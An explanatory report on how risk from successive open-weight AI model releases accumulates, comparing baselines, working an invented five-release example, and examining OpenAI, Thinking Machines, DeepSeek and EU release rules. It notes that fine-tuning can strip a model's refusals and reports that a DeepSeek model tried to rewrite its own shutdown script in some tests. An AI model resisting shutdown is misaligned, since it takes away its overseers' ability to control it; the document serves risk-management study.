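# Attributing cumulative risk across a sequence of open-weight AI releases

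## What marginal risk is, and how small steps add up

An AI language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. The company that trains a model decides who gets the file. People can use a closed model only through its provider's website, app or programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them.

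Open-weight models let universities, small firms and poorer countries work with systems they could never afford to train. They also give access to people who want to write malware or make a pathogen. So a developer about to publish weights usually asks how much risk the release would add to what is already available. The answer can correctly be "very little" for every release while the total risk from all of them keeps growing. Attributing cumulative risk means working out how large that total is and how much of it each release accounts for.

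### A release that nobody can take back

Once weights are public, nobody can recall them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that drew on more than 100 experts, distinguishes casual misusers from determined ones. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the copies they host, which is a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who has saved a copy or finds a reposted one still has the model. Flaws are hard to repair for the same reason. The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

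Safeguards do not last either. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a few steps of fine-tuning (further training, here on a small set of examples) can often remove the refusals, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their acknowledgement is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open-weight models itself. Not every misuser needs the skill to do this, since one competent team can remove a model's refusals and repost it for everyone else to download. Assessors therefore learn too little from testing a model as its developer ships it. The remedy is worst-case fine-tuning, in which assessors train the model further themselves to find the most harmful capability that a misuser could draw from it.

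Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Earlier releases therefore still count when adding up risk over many releases, since people can go on using and combining the older models. By contrast, when a railway scraps its old signals and installs new ones, it also removes whatever danger the old ones posed.

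### Absolute risk and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total amount of risk, while marginal risk is the risk in a world with the release minus the risk in a stated baseline. Nearly everything that follows depends on the choice of baseline.

The idea of marginal risk is older than the AI debate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), points to its use in nuclear energy and transport. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

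The standard reference for open models is Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a large model used as the base for many applications.) They wrote it that February, soon after a US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of models with published weights. Researchers disagreed sharply about the danger, and Kapoor and colleagues thought much of the disagreement came from unstated comparisons. For example, an open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but this is less alarming given that the same information is on the public internet.

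Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step risk assessment. The assessor first identifies a threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. Next, the assessor weighs the evidence that open models add to the risk and considers how easily defenders could respond to the addition. The last step is to record the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to evaluate seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said this did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies on their own did not show that open models had increased the risk to society.

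Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that searches automatically for security holes, in part because defenders can use the same tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, many such models ran on a phone or laptop, and victims had already come forward. Their judgement about security holes applied to the models of early 2024, and they expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

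The six steps are ambiguous about the baseline, though few people had reason to worry about this at the time. The second and third steps describe a world "absent open foundation models", while the fourth compares open models with "the status quo", which in 2024 already included open models such as Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion. The two comparisons give similar answers when only a few capable models are public, but may give different ones after years of releases. Kapoor and colleagues also allow other, "possibly hypothetical" baselines, such as the developer offering the same model only through a programming interface. Another possible baseline is a no-open-release world, in which nobody published any weights but closed models and other technology kept developing. Nobody can observe such a world, but it may still be the right comparison.

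### Baselines that stand still and baselines that move

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, names the two comparisons. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The label "pre-AI" is a little loose, since 2023 had chatbots, but the important thing is that the baseline stays fixed at that date.

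More generally, baselines can be fixed or rolling. A fixed baseline stays at one date or one level of technology, regardless of later releases. A rolling baseline includes the models available on the day of release, so it changes with every release. Williams and colleagues list four baselines that an assessor of AI models might use: human performance on a task, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The first two are fixed, or nearly so, and the last two are rolling.

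Chen and Alaga reviewed the safety policies that AI developers had adopted and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. Without a specified baseline, "no significant marginal risk" has no clear meaning. It could mean that a model adds no significant risk beyond the technology of 2023, or that it is no worse than the most dangerous model released so far. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* again described developers' baselines as heterogeneous. It contrasted them with practice in most mature safety-critical industries, which test a system against acceptance criteria set in advance, within a stable baseline.

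Chen and Alaga worried most about a drift towards post-AI baselines, because each model could then look incrementally safe while the risks of AI development together became unacceptable. They recommended that developers say whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI, be more transparent about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high. The last recommendation is much harder to follow for open-weight models than for closed ones. A provider can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards. If the aggregate risk comes from published weights, society can only build better defences and hold back further releases, and neither removes a model that is already out.

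Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum is the large AI companies' industry body, and its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the trade-off from their perspective. A static historical standard is consistent and clear, but it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A marginal assessment responds to changing circumstances, but it may let risk escalate gradually, which the Forum calls "risk creep". The Forum did not choose between the two approaches and suggested that companies might harmonise their practices.

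A developer using a rolling baseline must also decide whether to include closed models. Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight ones at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If closed models count, the baseline will usually contain something stronger than the new open-weight model, and the marginal risk of publishing will look close to zero. One good reason for caution, given in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that a provider can make a closed model unavailable very quickly, while nobody can do that with published weights. Suppose that a closed model and a new open-weight model are equally useful to a would-be poisoner. On the day of release, the open-weight model adds little risk. If the closed model's provider improves its safeguards a month later, the open-weight model becomes the poisoner's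 only source. Its marginal risk has then gone up although nobody has changed the model, and the developer can no longer undo the release.

### Five invented releases

In the following example, whose numbers are all invented, five developers each publish one open-weight model, in the order R1 to R5. Risk is the expected (average) number of catastrophes per 1,000 years if the world stayed in its present state. Closed models and society's defences stay the same, so the releases account for the whole change in risk.

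| Point in time (invented example) | Expected catastrophes per 1,000 years | Stepwise increase | Cumulative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 1.0 | – | – |
| After R1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After R2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| After R3 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| After R4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| After R5 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The stepwise increase is the risk that a release adds to the risk from everything released before it. The cumulative increase is the risk that all releases so far have added to the fixed baseline, which here is the 1.0 before R1. Over the sequence, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given decade rises from about 1% to about 3%.

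Now suppose that all five developers report their figures accurately and follow the same rule, which forbids publishing a model whose stepwise increase is 1.0 or more. Every release passes, since the largest step is 0.6. Yet the total risk rises by 2.0, twice the increase that the rule forbids in a single release, and ends at three times its starting level.

### Why a limit on steps does not limit the total

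The example is not a freak of the chosen numbers. Write T₀ for the risk before any release and Tₙ for the risk after the n-th. The stepwise increase of the n-th release is sₙ = Tₙ − Tₙ₋₁. Add up the steps:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = (T₁ − T₀) + (T₂ − T₁) + … + (Tₙ − Tₙ₋₁) = Tₙ − T₀

Every level between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. So the steps sum exactly to the cumulative increase. This holds even if the models overlap and help misusers with many of the same things, because each step counts only what is new at the time. (The effects that the models would have had on their own, each released into a world without the others, need not sum to the total.)

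Suppose next that a rule keeps every step below a fixed limit L. After n releases, the total has risen by less than n × L, so five releases under a limit of 1.0 add less than 5.0. But this ceiling rises with each release, so the rule limits the total only if something also limits the number of releases. Otherwise, a long enough run of permitted steps can exceed any total. With steps of 0.5, half the limit, 201 releases add more than 100 catastrophes per 1,000 years.

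If L is zero, no release may add any risk, so the total cannot rise. GAMAB works this way for transport. It requires a new system to be "at least as good" and so tolerates no increase, which makes it a less reassuring precedent than it seems for an AI release rule that tolerates small ones. The total can also stay bounded if the allowance shrinks with each release. If the first release may add 0.5, the next 0.25, the next 0.125 and so on, the total never reaches 1.0. But whoever writes such a schedule has in effect set a cumulative risk budget, a cap on the total increase that each release partly uses up.

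Percentage limits on the risk each release adds are worse than limits in absolute amounts. In the invented example, each release adds between 20% and 27% to the level just before it, so a limit of 30% over the current level would allow all five. It would also allow larger absolute increases as the level rose. Ten releases that each added 30% would multiply the risk by nearly fourteen. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as a baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk, and a percentage limit against a rolling baseline can easily produce it. The document calls it a "slippery slope" to make open-weight releases depend on comparison with earlier ones.

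The rule does nothing to stop total risk from rising, but the proof does not show that it must rise. A step can also lower the total, for instance when a release helps defenders more than attackers.

Critics of marginal risk point to two ways a limit on steps fails in practice, and the example shows both. One is that risk can rise in smaller steps. Assume that risk in this invented example depends only on the open frontier, the most capable open-weight model available in a given risk domain at a given time. If R5 had come first, it would have raised the level from 1.0 to 3.0, a step of 2.0, and the rule would have stopped it. R5 passes only because R1 to R4 had already raised the baseline. A developer could get a dangerous model past the rule by publishing a few weaker versions first, but ordinary incremental progress has the same effect even if nobody intends it.

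This dependence on order also makes the 0.6 that R5 adds a poor guide to R5's share of the 2.0. Other rules for dividing the total, such as the Shapley value, do not depend on which release came last. The Shapley value gives each release its average added effect over all possible orders.

The total can also grow because there are more developers, even if the rule is changed to limit how much risk each one may add in a given period. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the risk goes up by about 10% that month, and each company can show that it kept to 1%. This calculation is crude. It overstates the rise where the models are near-copies of each other, because the second copy gives misusers little that the first didn't. It may understate the rise where competition makes everyone less careful.

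Williams and colleagues describe a similar "boiling frog" dynamic among companies that relax their safeguards to match a rival's. Each company may reasonably judge that it adds little risk, and the total added risk may go unnoticed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* applies the phrase to shifting baselines in general.

### What marginal analysis gets right

Marginal risk is still worth assessing. Williams and colleagues, who are among the more careful critics of the approach, call it sensible in general. The main reason is that a difference in risk is easier to measure than an absolute level. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little evidence from which to estimate their absolute probability, so nobody has a number like the 1.0 at the top of the invented table. Researchers can measure a difference with a human-uplift study, which compares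 how far people get on a dangerous task with and without an AI model. The result is informative about the model even if nobody knows how many people would ever seriously attempt the task.

The other reason is fairness, or perhaps just accuracy. After R5's release, risk is 2.0 above the fixed baseline, but 1.4 of that was there before R5. If its developer had kept the weights private, the level would have stayed at 2.4, not returned to 1.0. Someone deciding whether to publish R5 needs to know what publication would change, and the rolling baseline measures that. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that a model adds minimal net risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The fixed baseline shows the same developer how much risk has risen over the whole sequence, so both figures seem worth having.

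Still, assessors should be slow to conclude that a near-duplicate adds no risk. Williams and colleagues describe three conditions that would have to hold for a company to lower its safeguards to a rival's level without raising the risk of misuse, and these carry over well to open-weight releases. Bad actors would have to know that the existing risky model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since different models may have complementary strengths.

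Small errors of this kind also add up. To extend the invented example, suppose the best available study cannot detect a step smaller than 0.1. If twenty releases each add 0.09, a study of each one will find no detectable increase, but the total rise will be 1.8, almost as much as R1 to R5 added.

The best-known warning about cumulative risk comes from Bengio and colleagues, who present marginal risk as one approach to open-weight models. They caution that estimating how a release will change downstream risk is complex and depends on context, and that the increases from successive releases "can compound over time into substantial increases in total risk", even if each one appears acceptable. They are describing a possibility, which the arithmetic above supports, and do not report that anyone has measured the total and found it too high. Tse and colleagues repeated the warning in November 2026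 and advised developers to review periodically how far capabilities have risen over the whole run of releases, and to ask whether the bar for publishing should change as a result. The advice is sensible, but each developer would have to monitor a trend that, as with R1 to R5, no single developer produces.

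## Checking whether a release rule limits the total

Whether a release rule limits the total risk depends on what the assessor compares the new model with, whether that baseline changes once the new model is public, and whether there is also an absolute limit that stays the same however many models came before.

The rule in the invented example does not limit the total risk. The assessor compares each model with the world just before its release, so the baseline moves every time, and there is no absolute limit. As a result, R1 to R5 all pass while the risk triples. A moving baseline does no harm if something else limits the total, such as a tolerance of zero or a ceiling that does not depend on what others have published.

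An absolute limit can apply to each model or to the total risk from all releases. A developer might set a per-model limit, for example, by deciding never to publish a model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. This rule caps the total only to the extent that the total depends on the most capable model. The total can keep rising if many models below the limit each add a little, perhaps because they are good at different things or run on cheaper machines.

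### gpt-oss and Inkling

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could before the release. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and gave it access to a web browser during training. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

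The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" capability level in both domains. The comparison with open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, was less reassuring. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability of open models but did not substantially advance the frontier.

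"High" comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat, beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, OpenAI had an absolute limit on each model as well as a comparison with a moving baseline. gpt-oss stayed within the absolute limit even after training meant to push it over.

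Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Neither model was among the most capable at the frontier, so the company mainly considered whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It concluded that this was unlikely (Thinking Machines Lab, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026).

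The company had itself evaluated the models on weapons-related science, offensive hacking, harmful requests (including ones in which the model could use tools), and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The models' results on all of these were in line with those of other open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which tried to draw out dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking capabilities, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities.

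Thinking Machines Lab recognised that benchmark scores could miss some of the risk. It called the finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful capabilities easier to use. This is better than comparing scores alone, but the baseline still changes as new models are released.

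The two decisions are part of one sequence. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1 and other models that were already public. By the following July, gpt-oss was also public, so the baseline for Inkling included any marginal biological capability gpt-oss had added. Inkling is now part of the baseline for the next release. Nobody in this sequence had to add up the increases. They may well have been tiny, and "in line with other open-weight models" suggests that Inkling's was close to zero, but comparing each release with existing models would give much the same answer even if the baseline had been rising for years.

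Thinking Machines Lab also wrote that a model held back today "can become less risky as the ecosystem changes", so its developer may be able to publish it later. The company was thinking of better defences, such as organisations patching their software faster, which would reduce the risk. The marginal risk of a held-back model would also fall if a rival published something similar, but the total risk would have risen. In the invented example, R5 adds 0.6 if it follows R4. If another developer first published a model that raised the total to 2.9, R5 would add only 0.1. A developer who reconsiders a held-back model should say whether defences have improved or a rival has published a similar model.

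### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 was in OpenAI's baseline, published a more elaborate rule on 3 December 2026, in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk (here, the risk of large-scale harm). The next day the news site Guancha (观察者网) noticed that the file was no longer on DeepSeek's website. Its article, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), drew on copies that social media users had saved. The removal makes the document's standing uncertain, but its content is still of interest because DeepSeek tried to combine moving comparisons with fixed limits and wrote the word "cumulative" into the assessment.

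DeepSeek offers its models through its website and programming interface, and as downloadable weights. The policy requires separate approvals for hosted access and for releasing the weights, so approval for the first does not guarantee approval for the second. The assessors look at four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of large numbers of people, and loss of control. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, according to 赵's report for the Beijing News, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (2026). In each domain, the assessors ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

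Asking what a model is inclined to do is less useful for published weights than for a hosted model, because a misuser who can retrain the model can also change its inclinations.

DeepSeek tests every release candidate without the filters used in its hosted service, because those filters are not released with the weights. Some evidence suggests that they matter. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that a recent evaluation by the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails, and in 12% with them. But removing the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so worst-case fine-tuning, as practised by OpenAI and Thinking Machines, is a more demanding test.

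The assessors then compare the candidate with two reference sets: the strongest models that anyone can download and the world's leading closed models. They compare the models separately in each domain and ignore overall rankings, because a model with unremarkable average scores could still be the most dangerous one available in a domain such as biology. They use the results to place the candidate in one of three tiers.

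L1 is for a model that is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in the domain. DeepSeek may publish it after its standard assessment.

L2 is for a model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. The assessors must carry out a red-line analysis of how close the model comes to outcomes that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* for the technology site Zhidongxi, lists three further conditions. DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly, giving priority to those that still work after release. It must finish the tests that are run without guardrails and consider releasing the model in stages. Its ethics committee must explicitly approve the release. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams such as management, safety, legal and product, and can invite outside experts.

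L3 applies to a model that matches or beats the leading closed models in a domain. DeepSeek may publish the model's weights only if the red-line analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company has recorded that margin internally. The committee must approve these releases too.

DeepSeek commits to not releasing a model at any tier if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) says the steps it can take instead include pausing the release, substituting another version and removing the dangerous capability. Removal is becoming a practical option in China. 观察者网 noted that Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models so that publishing the weights would be less risky.

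### Running the five releases through the tiers

Suppose all five developers in the invented example follow DeepSeek's policy, and models rank in the same order by risk as by capability. The best closed models are at 2.6, meaning that publishing the weights of an equally capable model would take the risk to 2.6. The closed models themselves add no risk because their providers' safeguards work. The last column shows what happens if closed models improve to 3.2 before R5 comes out.

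| Release (invented example) | Risk after release | Risk before release | Tier, closed models at 2.6 | Tier, closed models at 3.2 before R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | L2 | L2 |
| R2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | L2 | L2 |
| R3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | L2 | L2 |
| R4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | L2 | L2 |
| R5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | L3 | L2 |

R1 is the first open-weight model, and R2, R3 and R4 each beat every earlier one. All four stay below the closed models, so each is L2. R5 beats the closed models, so it is L3. If the closed models reach 3.2 before R5 is released, R5 is L2, even though its weights and its usefulness to a poisoner are the same.

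DeepSeek's tiers are clearly better in one respect than the limit on steps, which R5 passed only because it came last. Under the tiers, R5 is L3 whether it comes first or last, as long as closed models stay at 2.6. A developer cannot move a model out of L3 by publishing weaker versions first, because they do not change the closed reference set.

If assessors have measured capability correctly, no number of L1 releases can raise the open frontier, because a model in L1 is by definition weaker than the strongest open-weight model in the domain. An L1 release can still raise the risk, because the model may be cheaper to run, easier to adapt, or strong at one step of an attack where the frontier model is weak. Assessors could miss these differences if they assign a single tier to a domain as broad as "chemical and biological risks".

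An L2 release can raise the frontier, and R1 to R4 all do. L2 models are limited only by the level of the closed models, which rises whenever a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic improves its best model. So the tiers alone would let the open frontier closely follow the closed frontier upwards indefinitely. The closed reference set is also a poor fixed limit because closed-model providers have no reason to consider what their progress will allow others to publish. An improvement that is safe behind a provider's filters lowers the tier of every open-weight model it overtakes.

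Developers could also wait. If R5's developer cannot show a safety margin, it can hold the model until closed models have passed 3.0 and submit it again as L2. If another company publishes a stronger open-weight model in the meantime, R5 drops to L1 and needs no red-line analysis.

### What the red lines can hold

If the tiers do not stop the total from rising, only the red lines can, and they work if they are fixed. Suppose the red line in the invented example is at 2.8 and the committee wants a margin of at least 0.3. An L3 model may then take the risk to at most 2.5. This allows R4 but not R5, so the cumulative increase stops at 1.4, provided that risk depends only on the open frontier. R5 would still be over the line even if closed models reached 3.2 or 30.

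The safety margin is less secure than the line itself, because other companies' progress can remove part of it. According to accounts of the policy, DeepSeek states the requirement for a recorded safety margin for L3 but not for L2. A model at 2.7 would be L3 while closed models stood at 2.6, and its margin of 0.1 would be too small. Once closed models reached 3.2, the same model would be L2, and the committee could approve it without finding any particular margin. The effective ceiling would have risen from 2.5 to 2.8 and would stop there, which is much better than rising without limit.

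There is a bigger gap at L1. Suppose a developer with no red lines publishes a model at 3.0, and DeepSeek then finishes one at 2.9. DeepSeek's model is over the red line of 2.8, but it falls in L1 because it is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, and L1 requires no red-line analysis. Only DeepSeek's general commitment not to publish when the remaining risk is unacceptable could still stop the release, and whether it would depends on the baseline. The model's risk looks small compared with a world that already contains the 3.0 model, but it is too high when measured against the red line. DeepSeek could close the gap by requiring a red-line analysis whenever the strongest open-weight model is itself near or over a red line.

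DeepSeek's red lines come from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. According to 观察者网, there are five kinds of red line across the four domains, and the analysis describes each by where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. This ties the limit to outcomes in the world, so other companies' releases do not shift it. But ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, sets no fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. A committee that has just approved one model will find it fairly easy to approve the next, slightly more capable one. A written record would help, since anyone who compared the entries could see if the safety margin shrank with each release. Outsiders cannot make that comparison if the company does not publish the entries.

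The most unusual part of the policy is what it requires assessors to record. 程 lists five items for each kind of harm: its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, the marginal contribution and the cumulative contribution. The last two correspond roughly to the stepwise and the cumulative increase. Few developers have committed to recording both, and having to record the cumulative contribution at least makes assessors consider it.

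Still, "cumulative contribution" is ambiguous. Suppose one company made both R2 and R5. The marginal contribution of R5 is 0.6. The cumulative contribution could be 0.9, the sum of that company's two steps, or it could be 2.0, the increase from all five releases, which describes the world in which R5 will be used. DeepSeek would also need to fix a starting date to give either figure a definite value. Recording the figure won't limit the total unless DeepSeek withholds a release when the figure is too high, and DeepSeek's account of its tiers includes no such rule.

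Tse and colleagues wrote a companion framework for open-weight models in November 2026, on behalf of Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. They adopt the same red lines and add yellow lines, which are early warnings that a model needs stronger protection. They argue that developers should act at lower capability levels for open-weight models than for closed ones. A provider's filters and access controls reduce the risk from a closed model, but no comparable safeguards apply once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. This argument seems right, and it implies that a company should not publish a model merely because an equally capable closed one is already available.

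They also add societal resilience, or how well a society can prevent and absorb harm, which is missing from 观察者网's description of DeepSeek's analysis. If defences improve, a given capability carries less risk, so a limit on risk allows stronger models. A limit on capability is easier to check, but it does not adjust to changes in defences and will eventually look either too strict or too lax.

On the three questions, the framework from Tse and colleagues does better than a purely comparative rule because its red lines are absolute. But it covers only open-weight models whose capabilities in risky domains "approach or match the current frontier", a restriction meant to spare the many small and harmless models from needless procedure. As the frontier rises, a model that was in scope one year could fall out of scope the next, with no change in what it can do. This is another instance of the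 L1 gap. An absolute limit has to apply to every model that might cross it, not only to those near the frontier.

Their advice to review the whole run of releases periodically would partly make up for this, because a reviewer looking back over several years would notice the climb. But they leave the developer to decide what to do about it. The reviewer might recommend a higher bar for publishing, or might conclude that the world had got used to the new level.

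### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU's code

Comparing a new model with an earlier one does not necessarily let risk drift upward across releases. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter sets lighter obligations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators.

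The developer has to show this separately for each systemic risk. It must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. There must also be no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would increase the risk.

Such comparisons can drift only if a developer can chain them. Suppose model A has had a full assessment, and the developer shows that B is similarly safe. If B could then serve as the reference for C, and C for D, the negligible differences would add up, as the undetectable steps of 0.09 did in the earlier example.

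The code largely prevents this by restricting which models can serve as the reference. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through the full process of risk assessment and mitigation, with a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also understand well how the model works and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. On a natural reading, B does not qualify because it was exempt from part of the process, so the developer of C must compare it with A. If each new model may differ from A by no more than 0.05, that limit still applies to the hundredth model, whereas a chain of a hundred comparisons, each with the previous model, could have allowed a total difference of 5.

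Total risk can still grow in two ways. First, a developer can put a riskier model through the full process, and if that model passes, it becomes a new reference at a higher level of risk. This is legitimate as long as the full process contains a real limit, but under the code companies set their own acceptable level of risk, subject to scrutiny by the AI Office. Second, the code does not limit how many models can rely on one reference. If A is an open-weight model, a hundred models as safe as A could add up to much more risk than A alone, especially if people can combine them.

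Even so, other rule-makers could copy the code's method. An assessor can compare a new model with an existing one without letting the baseline shift with each release, as long as a model can become a reference only after a full assessment.

### Limits that loosen when a rival's do

Some absolute limits include a clause letting the company relax them if a competitor does not observe similar ones. Williams and colleagues examined these clauses in October 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had one. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

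Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

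The companies' justification is that restraint by one developer does little good if others carry on. Anthropic made the point more broadly in February 2026, when it revised its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

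This argument is serious because a company that refuses to publish a near-copy of a public model may give up income, influence and research while preventing almost no harm. Williams and colleagues reply that the harm prevented is that small only if the three conditions given earlier hold, on what misusers know, how easily they can switch and whether they gain from using two models together. They doubt that these conditions will usually hold. The argument also supports only clauses that let a company match a rival, not those that let it go further because the extra step is small.

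In the invented example, suppose that every developer except R4's has an absolute limit of 2.0. R1, R2 and R3 stay within the limit, and R4, which has none, then takes the risk to 2.4. If the remaining developers may only match what is already public, R5 at 3.0 is still forbidden, and the level stays at 2.4. If they may publish anything that adds less than 1.0 to the current level, R5 is allowed because it adds 0.6, and the level rises to 3.0. In both cases the least careful developer takes the risk past everyone else's limit, but in the second case the others can then raise it further.

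OpenAI's version is closer to matching, since OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the rival. Its check that overall risk would not meaningfully increase is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI would make it after the rival's release had already raised the risk. Anthropic's 2025 wording was closer to the second kind, since it relied on Anthropic's own increment being small.

Companies do not always use the freedom they have given themselves. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reported for the business outlet Yicai that OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Both did so while rivals kept going. However, delays to training are weak evidence about how either company would treat an open-weight release.

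The companies wrote these clauses mainly for closed models, whose filters a company can tighten again if the rival restores its safeguards. A company that applied such a clause to published weights could not reverse its decision in this way. Even if R4's developer later persuaded every site to delete R4, the matching model that someone else had published in response would still be available.

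## Measuring the whole sequence against one fixed reference

A limit on the total is of little use unless someone knows how much the risk from open-weight models has risen since a fixed date. In the invented example, the table shows this cumulative increase as 2.0, but for real models someone has to build the table first.

Nobody can observe the risk directly, so assessors first measure dangerous capability, meaning how well a model does the tasks a misuser would need done, and then estimate how much risk that capability brings. Measuring capability is laborious but feasible, while estimating the risk involves a good deal of guesswork.

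### Building the series

The assessor first chooses a single risk domain and a reference date. The date should fall before the releases that people worry about, but late enough to reconstruct what was possible then. The end of 2023 would suit many purposes. For hacking, the reference can be the score of the best open-weight model of that time, since its weights are still available. For laboratory work, it should be the performance of people with the tools of 2023. This is getting hard to measure because a control group with a search engine will now probably see AI-written answers at the top of the page.

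The assessor next lists the releases, but cannot include all of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) mentions thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. To plot the open frontier, the assessor needs only the models that might have been the most capable in the domain when they came out, plus any variants that someone has since made more dangerous.

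A model joins the series on the day its weights become downloadable. Xu reports in *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* that Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company held back the weights while it finished its safety work. Until its weights came out, GLM-5.3 was a closed model and did not belong in the series.

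Evaluators then give every model on the list the same tests, with the same number of attempts, computing budget, tools and instruction wording. For example, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of words) per attempt. AISI has 96 such tasks, but used the 70 that allow comparison with older models.

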